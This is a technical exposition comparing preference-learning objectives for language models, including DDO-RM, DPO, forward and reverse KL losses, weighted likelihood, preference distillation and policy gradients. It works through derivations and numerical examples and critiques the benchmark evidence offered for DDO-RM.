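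In *Learning Generative Ranking Policies for Whole-Page Optimization*, Qiu, Hua and colleagues (2026) train a model at Meta that picks the items on a recommendation page one by one. In each round of training, the model makes a few passes over fixed targets. The updated model then generates new pages, which they use to build the next round's targets. In their ablations, part of the improvement over earlier methods came from rebuilding the data with the updated model, so a target that is useful in one round can become less useful in later ones.

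### Why the gradient must not flow through the target

Recomputing $q$ from the current scores creates a trap for the programmer. Automatic differentiation follows every path from the weights to the loss, including the one through $q$, unless the code blocks it. If the code leaves that path open, the derivative becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = (p_i - q_i) - q_i \big(\log p_i + H(q, p)\big)$$

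where $H(q,p)$ is the cross-entropy. The additional term changes what training minimizes. The loss can now reach zero by putting all the probability on any single candidate, because the target then puts all its probability there too.

Suppose the better of two responses has a probability of 0.1 and the tilt multiplies its odds by $e^{0.5}$, giving it a target probability of 0.155. If $q$ is held constant, the derivative of the loss with respect to the response's score is −0.055, so training raises the score. If the gradient also flows through $q$, the derivative is +0.233, so training lowers the score about four times as strongly. Even when the rewards are equal, letting the gradient flow through $q$ makes training favour whichever response is already more likely.

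Kaddour's sample code detaches $q$ from the computation before the update, so no gradient flows through it. Zhang and colleagues do not say in the DDO-RM paper whether their program does the same. They describe the update as distillation, which implies a constant target, since a teacher's probabilities do not change with the student's weights. But anyone implementing the method from the published algorithm has to add the detaching step.

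### Forward or reverse KL

Minimizing the cross-entropy minimizes the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. One could minimize the reverse divergence instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here the weights affect both the logarithm and the probabilities in front of it. Using the softmax derivative $\partial p_i / \partial s_j = p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, gives

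$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}{\partial s_i} = p_i \left( \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \right)$$

These coefficients also sum to zero and vanish at $p = q$. Before the first step, $\log(p_i/q_i)$ equals $\log Z - \kappa r_i$. Subtracting its average under $p$ removes $\log Z$, and the coefficient becomes $-\kappa p_i \tilde r_i$. The first step on the reverse KL is therefore exactly a policy-gradient step on the candidates. Qu and colleagues prove this for the case where all candidates start with equal probability and use it to connect their method to GRPO.

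In the running example, the coefficients are (0.225, −0.015, −0.210) for the reverse KL and (0.236, 0.038, −0.274) for the forward KL. The coefficients for B have opposite signs. The reverse KL raises B's score because its reward of 2 is above the current average of 1.9, while the forward KL lowers B's score because its target probability is below its current probability.

The difference is larger for good responses that the policy considers unlikely, because the reverse coefficient is proportional to $p_i$. Suppose there are two candidates and the better one has a probability of 0.001. A tilt that multiplies its odds by $e^5$ gives it a target probability of 0.129. The forward KL then pushes its score up with a coefficient of 0.128, and the reverse KL with one of 0.005, which is about 26 times smaller. The reverse coefficients also have no fixed bound, unlike the forward ones. In the running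 example, making the rewards 100 times larger multiplies the initial reverse coefficients by 100, to 22.5, −1.5 and −21.

Minimizing the forward KL and minimizing the reverse KL give the same result if the network can match $q$ exactly, but different results if it can't. Suppose short and long answers to a question are both good, a medium-length one is bad, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002. Suppose also that the network can only raise or lower the answers' scores in proportion to their length. The forward KL becomes very large if either good answer has a probability near zero. It is lowest when all three answers have a probability of one third, so the network gives the bad answer a third of the time. The reverse KL is lowest when one good answer has more than 99% of the probability, so the network rarely gives the bad answer or the other good one.

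Qu and colleagues quantify the forward KL's tendency to keep candidates with a lower bound. If a candidate's target probability is at least $\alpha$ and the forward KL is at most $D$, its probability under the policy exceeds $\alpha e^{-D/\alpha - 1}$. For $\alpha = 0.25$ and $D = 0.05$, the bound is 0.075. It is much weaker for unlikely candidates, falling to 0.000025 for $\alpha = 0.01$ and the same $D$. The reverse KL gives no such lower bound, since dropping a candidate with a target probability of 0.25 increases the reverse KL by at most 0.29 nats.

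The reverse KL is arguably a better objective than the forward KL, because minimizing it is the same as maximizing expected reward minus the KL penalty, the problem whose solution defined $q$. Minimizing the forward KL has the same solution but ranks imperfect policies differently. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in their own method, which derives its targets from one direction of the KL and fits them with the other.

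Shu and colleagues work out how much the mismatch can matter for full policies. If the ratio of target to policy probability is within 10% of 1 for every response, the reverse KL is at most 1.14 times the forward KL. If the ratio is within 50% of 1, the factor is 11. Without a limit on the ratio, no factor bounds the reverse KL. For example, a policy that gives a 1% chance to a response with a target probability of $e^{-1000}$ can have a forward KL of 0.01 and a reverse KL of 9.9. A policy with a low cross-entropy can therefore still do poorly on the original objective.

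A large network can probably fit the probabilities of 8 or 16 responses if it trains on them long enough. In practice, training stops well before that, so the size and direction of the early steps probably matter more than the different end points. Qu and colleagues found that the forward version usually preserved more varied solutions in their tests.

### Weighted likelihood

Both losses compare probabilities after rescaling them over the candidate set. An older and simpler loss leaves out the rescaling and uses the policy's full probabilities:

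$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is ordinary supervised training on the candidates, with each one counted in proportion to its weight. Both Kaddour and Qu et al. place advantage-weighted regression, a method from 2019, in this family. It multiplies the log-likelihood of each sampled action by an exponential of its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected.

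The losses push on the log-probabilities of the three candidates as follows, with positive numbers meaning upward:

| Loss | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL over the candidates | −0.236 | −0.038 | 0.274 | 0 |
| Reverse KL over the candidates | −0.225 | 0.015 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Weighted likelihood | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.474 | 1 |

Weighted likelihood pushes every candidate up, even A, the worst one. A can still lose probability, because responses compete within the full policy and C receives a stronger push. For distinct candidates, the relation between the losses is exact. Since $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \pi_\theta(C)\, p_i$, where $C$ in this formula is the whole candidate set and the scores are summed log-probabilities,

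$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -\sum_{i} q_i \log p_i - \log \pi_\theta(C)$$

So weighted likelihood is the normalized loss plus a term that raises the total probability of the candidates. The sum is smallest when the policy generates only these $K$ responses, in the proportions given by $q$.

As Kaddour and Qu and colleagues object, the coefficients of weighted likelihood never vanish, but the gradient on the network's weights does vanish if the policy reaches this minimum. The minimum is far away and undesirable, since reaching it means memorizing the samples.

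Weighted likelihood also adds noise to the gradient on fresh samples. LPO starts with $p_i = 1/K$, so the extra term contributes $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ to the gradient. This averages to exactly zero over all the responses the policy might produce, because their probabilities sum to one. At the first update, weighted likelihood therefore has the same average gradient as the normalized loss. But if all the rewards are equal, the normalized loss does not change the policy, while weighted likelihood moves it in a random direction. On later passes over the same samples, the extra term no longer averages to zero and pushes the policy toward memorizing them. This is consistent with the severe drop in accuracy that Qu and colleagues observed when they replaced LPO's loss with weighted likelihood and kept the same target.

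Weighted likelihood makes more sense when there is plenty of stored data. Shu and colleagues show that training with it minimizes the forward KL divergence to a policy whose probabilities are proportional to the sampler's probability times the weight. Their method, BOLT, samples from the reference policy and uses exponential weights, so its target policy is $\pi^*$.

Multiplying all the weights for one prompt by the same constant leaves its target unchanged but changes how much the prompt counts in training. With $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards of 0 or 1, the unnormalized weights $e^{r/\beta}$ would make a prompt that the reference policy gets right 90% of the time count about 90 times as much as one it gets right 1% of the time. BOLT avoids this by dividing by $Z$. For a given prompt, BOLT's target weights over the samples are the same as those of LPO's initial target when $1/\kappa = \beta$,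 so the two methods differ in the loss.

When every sample for a prompt is wrong, the estimate of $Z$ and each weight are 1, so BOLT trains the model to imitate its own wrong answers. LPO's gradient for that prompt is instead zero on the first step.

Rare correct answers also make the weights uneven. A bound derived by Shu and colleagues implies that if the reference policy is right 1% of the time and the target at least 90%, 1,000 samples from the reference policy give estimates no more precise than about 12 samples from the target would.

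In their theory, the best policy that writes only responses in a stored set $S$ falls short of the optimum by $\beta \log(1/\pi^*(S))$. They conclude that extra passes over the data cannot make up for responses that sampling missed. The formula gives sensible values when there are few possible responses, but extreme ones for long text. If each of 16 stored solutions has a probability of about $e^{-80}$ under $\pi^*$, and $\beta = 0.1$, the shortfall is about 7.7 on a scale where a correct answer earns 1. Almost all of that is the penalty for memorizing 16 exact texts. A useful network has to avoid memorizing them and instead apply what the good solutions have in common to new text.

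### The total probability of the candidates

The normalized loss avoids the pull toward memorization by ignoring $\pi_\theta(C)$, but it then fixes only the ratios between candidates. Suppose A, B and C start with 10% of the policy's total probability. These two policies match the target equally well:

| | A | B | C | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.900 |
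| Target reached, total nearly unchanged | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.047 | 0.900 |
| Target reached, total collapsed | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | 0.00047 | 0.999 |

In the last row, the best candidate is 40 times less likely than it was before training, and the loss is at its minimum.

This could hardly happen if each response had its own adjustable number, because reaching the target would then lower the candidates' total probability only from 10% to 9.7%. In a network, lowering one response's probability can also lower another's. The overlap between two responses is the inner product of their gradients, which measures how much raising one response raises the other. For example, a bad response might have an overlap of 4 with itself and 1.5 with a good response, whose overlap with itself is 1. A small step that pushes the good response up and the bad one down with equal strength changes the good one's log-probability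 in proportion to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the bad one's in proportion to 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. Both become less likely, but the gap between their log-probabilities widens in proportion to 2, so the loss falls. Both can also become less likely under DPO, which Fisch and colleagues observe can drive even the preferred responses' probabilities toward zero, and under the squared-error losses that compare only differences.

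The most direct remedy is to add $-\log \pi_\theta(C)$ back to the loss with a small weight. A weight of 0 gives the normalized loss and a weight of 1 gives weighted likelihood. The added term counteracts a fall in $\pi_\theta(C)$ but also encourages the policy to write bad candidates, so applying it only to responses with high rewards would be safer.

A KL penalty on the full policy does little to keep the candidates likely when its weight is as small as the 0.001 Kaddour used for GSM8K. Moving from the first row of the table above to the last produces a KL divergence from the old policy of only about 0.10 nats, provided the other responses keep their relative probabilities. The penalty would then add just 0.0001 to the loss, while matching the target reduces it by 0.205. The penalty is more effective against nonsense, since moving nearly all the probability to text that the old policy gave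 a probability of $e^{-50}$ would produce a divergence of about 50 nats and add 0.05 to the loss.

Token clipping in LPO limits how far probabilities can fall on one batch. As Qu and colleagues describe it, the clipping applies in both directions, so if other updates have pushed the probability of a token in a good response below the limit, the loss no longer raises it. The limits also reset with each new batch, so probabilities can still fall slowly over many batches.

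Qiu and colleagues remove the freedom altogether by extending the target to the responses they did not score. In their setting, the model chooses the next item on a page from a finite list, and they score only some of the items, each by completing the page and evaluating the result. If the scored items together have probability $m$, the target is

$$\hat q(a) = \begin{cases} \pi(a) & \text{if } a \text{ has no score} \\[4pt] m \cdot \dfrac{\pi(a)\, e^{\kappa r_a}}{\sum_{b} \pi(b)\, e^{\kappa r_b}} & \text{if } a \text{ has a score} \end{cases}$$

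where $r_a$ is the score of the page completed after item $a$ and the sum runs over the scored items. Applied to A, B and C, this gives the middle row of the table, and a policy in the last row would have a high loss. Qiu and colleagues prove that an exact update of this kind never lowers the expected page score, whichever items they choose to score. Unlike the bound for LPO, that guarantee covers everything the model might produce. It does assume exact scores and a model that matches its targets perfectly.

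The same idea works poorly for whole responses. One could treat "any other response" as a single extra candidate and keep its probability fixed, but the real candidates would then share a target weight of $m$. For the pair of 100-token responses discussed earlier, $m$ is about $10^{-35}$, so their gradient would be almost zero. Working token by token would avoid this, since a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but scoring eight alternatives at each position of a 500-token response would require 4,000 completions.

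For long text, drawing fresh samples during training is probably the most practical protection against probability moving to bad responses outside the candidate set. If that happens, those responses start to appear in later samples, and the reward model scores them. If they score worse than the other samples, training lowers their probability again. This correction fails when all the responses in a new sample are equally bad.

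DDO-RM's published experiment lacks this protection because it trains on fixed pairs, and its algorithm has neither a penalty on the full policy nor clipping. Zhang and colleagues' results can't show whether the candidates became less likely overall, because all three of their measures compare the scores of preferred and rejected responses with each other. If the scores of all the responses fell by the same amount, none of the measures would change.

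## Comparison with learning directly from preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It is the only method that Zhang and colleagues compared with DDO-RM.

### The DPO loss

Because the normalizer $Z(x)$ cancels from the difference between two rewards, Rafailov and colleagues could put the policy's implicit reward, $R_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, into the loss that normally trains a reward model:

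$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Minimizing this loss fits a reward model and a policy at the same time, because the same weights define both.

Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −80, with $\beta = 0.1$. Both implicit rewards start at zero, so the initial loss is 0.69. If training moves the log-probabilities to −95 and −85, the implicit rewards become 0.5 and −0.5, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the chosen response rises to 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss falls even though the policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, because the DPO loss depends on how much the log-probabilities change from the reference.

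The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_l) - R_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The sigmoid factor is the probability of the wrong preference under the policy's implicit rewards. It shrinks from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.05 when the reward gap reaches 3, but it never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimizes the loss.

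### DDO-RM with two candidates

With only two candidates, a target distribution is a single number, the probability of the chosen response. Write $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the policy's average log-probability per token on the two responses. DDO-RM's candidate probability and target are then

$$p_w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a_w - a_l}{\tau}\right), \qquad q_w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a_w - a_l + \eta\,(r_w - r_l)}{\tau}\right)$$

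and its loss is $-q_w \log p_w - (1-q_w)\log(1-p_w)$. This is the loss of an ordinary yes-or-no classifier whose label is $q_w$. DPO's loss has the same form, with a label of 1 and a different predicted probability.

*Beyond RLHF* proposes a label between these two. Its method, preference distillation, first trains a reward model and then uses $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, the share of judges that the reward model predicts would prefer the chosen response. The three methods compare as follows:

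| Method | Predicted probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$ | 1 |
| Preference distillation | $\sigma\big(\gamma \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$ | $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ |
| DDO-RM | $\sigma\big((a_w - a_l)/\tau\big)$ | $\sigma\big((a_w - a_l)/\tau + \kappa(r_w - r_l)\big)$ |

The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight given to differences in log-probability. Preference distillation has no reference policy inside the sigmoid, but in practice it adds a separate KL penalty for diverging from it.

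DDO-RM and preference distillation use only the reward model's scores to determine which response should gain probability. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels would therefore leave both losses unchanged. The human labels matter only if the reward model learned from them.

### When the reward model and the label disagree

The next table gives the label for the chosen response at three reward gaps, with $\kappa = 1$. A negative gap means the reward model scores the rejected response higher.

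| Reward gap $r_w - r_l$ | DPO | Preference distillation | DDO-RM, when $p_w = 0.5$ | DDO-RM, when $p_w = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

DDO-RM and preference distillation have identical labels when the policy gives both responses equal probability, but the labels diverge as the policy changes. When the gap is −2, preference distillation moves the chosen response's probability toward 0.12 and stops there, while DDO-RM keeps lowering it gradually toward zero. When the gap is 0.1, the responses are nearly tied, and preference distillation's target for the chosen response is 0.52. Under DDO-RM, 50 exact updates would raise that response's probability from 0.5 to 0.993. DDO-RM's label therefore doesn't reflect how uncertain the preference is, although a short training run may stop long before that matters.

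A reward model can be right and still disagree with a preference label. If a reward gap of 0.1 is correct, 48% of judges will still pick the lower-scoring response. DPO treats each of those votes as certain. When many similar pairs have conflicting labels, their effects on training largely cancel, but a network that can memorize individual pairs will also fit the random variation in the labels.

The target can also keep part of the human label. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) propose DP3O, which fits DPO's predicted probability to the label $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the human-preferred response 2 points below the other and $\alpha = 0.5$, the label is 0.56, so the human preference and the reward model's scores nearly cancel.

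### DDO-RM's benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared DDO-RM with DPO by training Pythia-410M, a small open language model, on UltraFeedback Binarized, a public dataset of chosen and rejected answers. They ran each method with three random seeds and tested the resulting models on held-out pairs.

They used three measures, all of which score a response by the policy's average log-probability per token. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. AUC is the chance that a randomly picked chosen response outscores a randomly picked rejected one, usually from a different prompt. The mean margin is the average score difference within a pair.

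| Measure | Method | Seed 42 | Seed 13 | Seed 3407 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | DPO | 0.5285 | 0.5205 | 0.5225 | 0.5238 |
| | DDO-RM | 0.5410 | 0.5630 | 0.5765 | 0.5602 |
| AUC | DPO | 0.5335 | 0.5301 | 0.5308 | 0.5315 |
| | DDO-RM | 0.5335 | 0.5388 | 0.5423 | 0.5382 |
| Mean margin | DPO | 0.1308 | 0.1384 | 0.1439 | 0.1377 |
| | DDO-RM | 0.2995 | 0.5196 | 0.7867 | 0.5353 |

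DDO-RM had the higher accuracy with every seed, but both methods were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.0005, which fits a test set of 2,000 pairs. On a set that size, guessing would score between 47.8% and 52.2% about 95% of the time, so DPO's accuracies are at or just above the top of that range. Zhang and colleagues give no result for the model before training, so it is unclear whether DPO improved the ranking.

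DDO-RM's lead averages 3.6 percentage points, but it was 1.3 with one seed and 5.4 with another. A standard 95% confidence interval based on three such differences runs from −1.7 to 9.0. The AUC difference is even smaller, at 0.007, and AUC is a poor measure here because text on some topics is more predictable than on others, regardless of quality.

The fourfold increase in mean margin overstates the improvement, because a policy can increase its margins by exaggerating differences it already had. If the margins followed a bell curve, the reported means and accuracies would imply a spread of about 2.3 nats per token for DPO and 3.5 for DDO-RM. Much of DDO-RM's larger average would then come with larger margins in both directions, including on pairs it ranks incorrectly.

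The scoring rule probably favours DDO-RM as well. DDO-RM trains the same average log-probabilities that the benchmark measures, while DPO's loss compares the policy with a reference. In the earlier example, DPO moved the two log-probabilities from −100 and −80 to −95 and −85. If the responses have equal lengths, the benchmark counts that pair as an error, although the implicit rewards now rank it correctly. *RewardBench*, a standard test for reward models, has a separate script that scores DPO models by their implicit rewards. Scoring Zhang and colleagues' DPO models this way would be a simple check, but someone would have to retrain them because the public repository doesn't include the trained weights.

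One argument for raw likelihood is that the policy generates text from its raw probabilities, but ranking two finished responses is a different task from writing one. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2026) argues that DPO and similar losses do not match the way a model generates text token by token. It proposes cutting both responses in a pair to the length of the shorter one, which raised scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by up to 11.8 points. Such a large gain from truncation suggests that a few points of pair accuracy are weak evidence about the quality of generated answers. Zhang and colleagues did not evaluate any generated text.

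The most serious problem is that only DDO-RM used a reward model. Zhang and colleagues do not name the reward model or report its accuracy on the test pairs. If that model was trained on a much larger set of comparisons, DDO-RM's lead may come from better data. A fairer baseline would run DPO on pairs relabeled by the same reward model.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the loss, the number of responses per prompt and the choice between implicit and explicit rewards as separate design decisions and tests them one at a time. The DDO-RM benchmark changes the label, the role of the reference, the treatment of length and the source of the preferences all at once. Zhang and colleagues call their results preliminary and suggest trying larger candidate sets next. They consider the two-candidate setting conservative for DDO-RM. This is plausible, but with only two candidates,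 the benchmark never tests a target over several responses.

### Tests of preference distillation

Zhang, Zhou and Cai ran a fairer test of whether a separate reward model helps. Their policy and reward model, both with 2.8 billion parameters, started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same pairs, so the reward model added no outside information. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the preference labels and evaluated the final policies. They repeated the test with 30% or 45% of the labels flipped. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's chosen responses.

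| Method | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Squared-error reward distillation | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

The second row is Fisch and colleagues' method, which fits implicit rewards to the reward model's score differences. In each round of iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

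With the original labels, DP3O beat DPO by 4.7 points but trailed iterative DPO by another 4.7, although Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe it as comparable to iterative DPO. DP3O took 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for DPO. The soft labels helped most when 30% of the labels were flipped. At 45%, the labels contain little information, and iterative DPO did far worse than the other methods, probably because it repeatedly turned an unreliable reward model's predictions into hard labels.

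A reward model can help even when it has seen only the data that DPO sees. Zhang, Zhou and Cai attribute this to a difference in what the two networks can fit. A reward model's final layer produces one number per response, whereas a DPO policy's implicit reward sums log-ratios over all tokens. When they trained both on randomly flipped labels, the policy memorized the labels completely, while the reward model remained at chance. A reward model that cannot memorize noisy labels has to average over them. In their theory, soft labels reduce the random variation in the loss but introduce any systematic errors the reward model makes.

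The advantage was smaller in tests with larger models. With Mistral-7B, DP3O's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length, was 17.6%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. With Llama-3-8B, the corrected rates were 19.3% for DP3O and 18.2% for DPO. Without the correction, DPO was slightly ahead on Llama, at 15.5% to 15.3%. Zhang, Zhou and Cai took the baseline results from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for part of these gaps.

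*Beyond RLHF* tests preference distillation without any share of the hard label. On the Reddit summarization test used for REBEL, the win rates against human-written summaries were:

| Method | Uses a reward model | 2.8 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| PMLE | no | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| REBEL | yes | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| Preference distillation | yes | 73.8% | 83.9% |

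Preference maximum likelihood estimation (PMLE) is DPO with the reference model moved out of the sigmoid and into a separate KL penalty. The large gap is between methods that use a reward model and those that don't. The soft label beats REBEL's squared error by only 1 to 3 points, and sampling error alone is nearly 2 points with 600 test prompts.

The pattern did not hold for general chat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had length-corrected scores of 54.5% after preference distillation, 53.2% after PMLE and 44.7% after DPO. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it scored 41.9% after preference distillation, 46.5% after PMLE and 45.1% after DPO. PMLE's results suggest that how a method handles the reference and the KL penalty can matter as much as the label.

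### When learning a reward first needs less data

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out when learning a reward first should beat DPO. They begin with unlimited data and perfect optimization, where the outcome depends only on what each network can represent:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
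| Policy can represent the optimal policy | Both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Learning a reward first is at least as good | Either can win |

A reward model that is too simple loses information that DPO could have used. Learning a reward first has the advantage when the policy is too limited, because the second step searches directly for the best policy the network can represent, while DPO finds the policy that best predicts preferences, which may be a different one. Training DPO on fresh samples does not always close that gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to make DPO's loss resemble the reward objective. When the reward model and the policy have exactly the same limitations, DPO performs as well as learning a reward first, and DPO with fresh samples can outperform both.

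In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, Shi and colleagues weakened the reward model or the policy by freezing some of its layers. The results matched the table. When both were weak, DPO did better, which they attributed to a particularly weak reward model.

With limited data, the reward may be simpler to learn than the policy. A reward model reads a finished response, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists. Suppose two opening words are equally good in themselves, and a good ending earns a reward of 2. The reference policy reaches a good ending 10% of the time after opening A and 60% of the time after opening B. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of A by a factor proportional to

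$$0.9 + 0.1\,e^{2} \approx 1.64$$

and that of B by one proportional to $0.4 + 0.6\,e^{2} \approx 4.83$. The reward model only has to recognize a good ending. The policy also has to learn how often each opening leads to one.

Shi and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about two-token responses described by $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward for the first token. With $n$ preference pairs, a reward model can reach an error of order $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. They cite evidence that about 4% to 8% of features matter in a fine-tuned reward model. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these bounds are about $345/n$ and $1000/n$, ignoring constants, so DPO would need roughly three times as much data.

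The theorem doesn't prove that a practical reward-learning method beats DPO when $n$ is around $d^2$ or larger, the range where DPO's lower limit applies. The better rate requires searching for the best fit that uses at most $k$ features, which is hard to compute in general. For an efficient method, the guarantee is only $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. At $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ in the example, that guarantee is about 0.019, while DPO's lower limit is 0.001. The experiments are more direct evidence, since they used ordinary training. With between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, especially with fewer pairs.

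Only part of this argument for reward models applies to DDO-RM. The advantage with a limited policy depends on maximizing expected reward over all responses the policy could write, but the DDO-RM benchmark used only stored pairs for training. *Beyond RLHF* analyses preference distillation in a similar setting and obtains the same error rate as for PMLE, which has no reward model, when both use the same responses. The rate improves if the responses come from a better starting model. It can also improve if the policy trains on its own samples, because the stored responses then affect only the reward model. These rates are upper bounds on the error, so they do not rule out a practical advantage like the one DP3O showed.

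### Why DPO can make preferred responses less likely

Researchers have repeatedly found that DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, including the preferred one. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the rejected one's falls by 30, the loss decreases by the same amount as if the chosen one's had risen by 10 and the rejected one's had fallen by 10.

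Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination and trace it to a missing part of the loss. For a single pair with implicit reward gap $\Delta$, DPO's loss splits into two terms:

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta + \Big[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\Delta)\Big]$$

The first term favours a wider gap, while the bracket is smallest at $\Delta = 0$ and holds the policy near the reference. The bracket doesn't depend on which response the judge preferred, so one could apply it to any two responses, labelled or not. If it covered all possible pairs, a chosen response could not fall relative to everything else without raising the loss. Standard DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs, so both responses in a pair can fall together without raising the loss.

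This explains why the loss allows the fall, but not why training produces it. Guo and colleagues list several explanations from earlier work. One is that the two responses have similar internal representations, which produces the kind of overlap described earlier. Another is that the loss changes the probability of the rejected response faster than that of the chosen one. A third is a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves probability mainly to whatever was already most likely.

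Guo and colleagues' remedy, PRO, adds one imaginary response that stands for all unlabelled text. Its probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses, so it needs no extra samples. For long responses, this probability is almost 1 under both the policy and the reference, so its implicit reward stays near zero and gives the labelled responses a fixed point of comparison. With $\beta = 0.1$, a labelled response whose log-probability falls by 10 nats incurs a penalty of 0.12 from this comparison, before weighting. Guo and colleagues choose the imaginary response's weight, so they can keep it from overwhelming the labelled ones.

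Soft labels do not remove the problem, because the losses of preference distillation and DDO-RM also depend only on differences. A label below 1 limits how wide the gap becomes, which may reduce how strongly training lowers the rejected response's probability.

### Giving each response its own target probability

A more direct solution is to specify how likely each response should be. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the target log-probability is the reference log-probability plus $r(x,y)/\beta$, minus $\log Z(x)$. With a reference log-probability of −100, a reward of 2, $\beta = 1$ and $\log Z(x) = 0.5$, the target is −98.5. If the response's log-probability falls to −110, it is 11.5 nats below the target, even if the gap to the rejected response is exactly right. The drawback of this approach is that $Z(x)$ no longer cancels.

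*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) takes this route by treating each response as equally likely to have come from the optimal policy or the reference. It trains the policy to predict which one, based on the log-ratio for that single response. The method estimates $Z(x)$ from the scored responses to the prompt. If the estimate is ten times too high, every target log-ratio is 2.3 nats too low, and training lowers the probability of both good and bad responses.

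Li, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Alignment Optimization*, also set explicit target probabilities with a reward model and train the policy toward them offline. They handle the normalizer through a principle they call prefix consistency, which links the normalizers of prompts that share a prefix. The standard formula already implies a link of this kind. If $Z(x,v)$ is the normalizer for the prompt followed by the token $v$, then

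$$Z(x) = \sum_v \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x)\, Z(x,v)$$

In the example with two opening words, the normalizers after A and B are 1.64 and 4.83. If the reference policy picks each opening half the time, the normalizer for the prompt is their average, 3.24, and the target probabilities of the openings are 0.25 and 0.75. Because the normalizers are linked in this way, their errors cannot be independent. Training can use this link to correct the errors, which it cannot do with a separate estimate for each prompt.

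Li and colleagues report that their method keeps the probabilities of preferred responses from falling and consistently outperforms existing direct methods on several base models. Unlike DPO, it needs a reward model, whose scores it uses to compare responses to different prompts as well as responses to the same prompt.

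## Comparison with policy-gradient methods

PPO and GRPO are two widely used methods for training language models on reward scores. They sample responses, score them, and make each one more or less likely according to its score, without building a target distribution.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

The quantity to increase is the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

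$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. The estimate doesn't require the normalizer $Z(x)$ or the gradient of the reward model.

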